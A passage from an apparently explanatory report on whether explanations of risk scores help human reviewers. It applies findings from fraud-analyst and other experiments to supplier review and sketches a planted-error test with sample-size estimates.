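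The fraud analysts had a little more information, since they could inspect addresses, purchases and account histories. But they usually decided within about a minute, which is enough time to read six highlighted inputs but not to check whether they were true. An order was only really investigated when they passed it to a senior colleague, who might phone the customer. Amarasinghe and colleagues assumed that this senior colleague always decided correctly, so their experiment doesn't measure what investigation achieves.

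Explanations should be more useful in supplier review than in any of these settings. A buyer may know that the supplier has a new owner, can ask its finance director about an unpaid invoice, and often has days to decide. These advantages are reasons for optimism, but they aren't evidence that explanations work better here. A reviewer with 200 referrals has no more time for each than a fraud analyst, and one who has never dealt with the supplier knows only what is in the file.

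### What carries over to suppliers

People's confidence is a poor test of an explanation. The fraud analysts became more confident without making better decisions, and so did the mixed group of 37, across datasets as different as card payments and maternal health. None of these experiments involved suppliers, but this is the finding most likely to apply to supplier scores, and buyers have no obvious protection against the same effect.

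The score probably influences reviewers too. Students relied on the score more than on anything except the facts, and people judging meals did far worse with bad advice than with none. A buyer should therefore expect some reviewers to accept a wrong referral even when the evidence against it is on the screen.

The findings about speed matter less here. Fifteen extra seconds matters to a retailer with thousands of orders to review, but not to a buyer deciding on a year's contract. The finding that attributions didn't help is harder to apply, because it came from tasks where people could seldom check the records behind the inputs. Attributions might help more when a reviewer uses them to choose which record to open. None of these experiments let people do that, and none tested reasons linked to sources and dates.

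A buyer who tries the planted-error test suggested earlier can borrow several features from the 2024 fraud experiment. One group should see only the score, and another should see irrelevant reasons of the same length as the real ones. The software should mix the conditions at random so that practice doesn't favour whichever comes last. The buyer should count both the number of mistakes and the cost of each.

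The buyer may not have enough files for this test. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 40% to 60% in the share of errors caught, the buyer needs about 95 planted errors in each group. If 5% of the files contain one, each group needs about 1,900 files, more than most buyers have. Planting errors in half the files would reduce this to 190, but reviewers would soon learn to suspect every record, which they would never do in their normal work. A rate of 15%, like the real fraud rate in the 2024 experiment, would still require more than 600 files per group. Smaller buyers could pool their files or settle for a test that can detect only a large improvement. If such a test found no difference, the links could still be useful.
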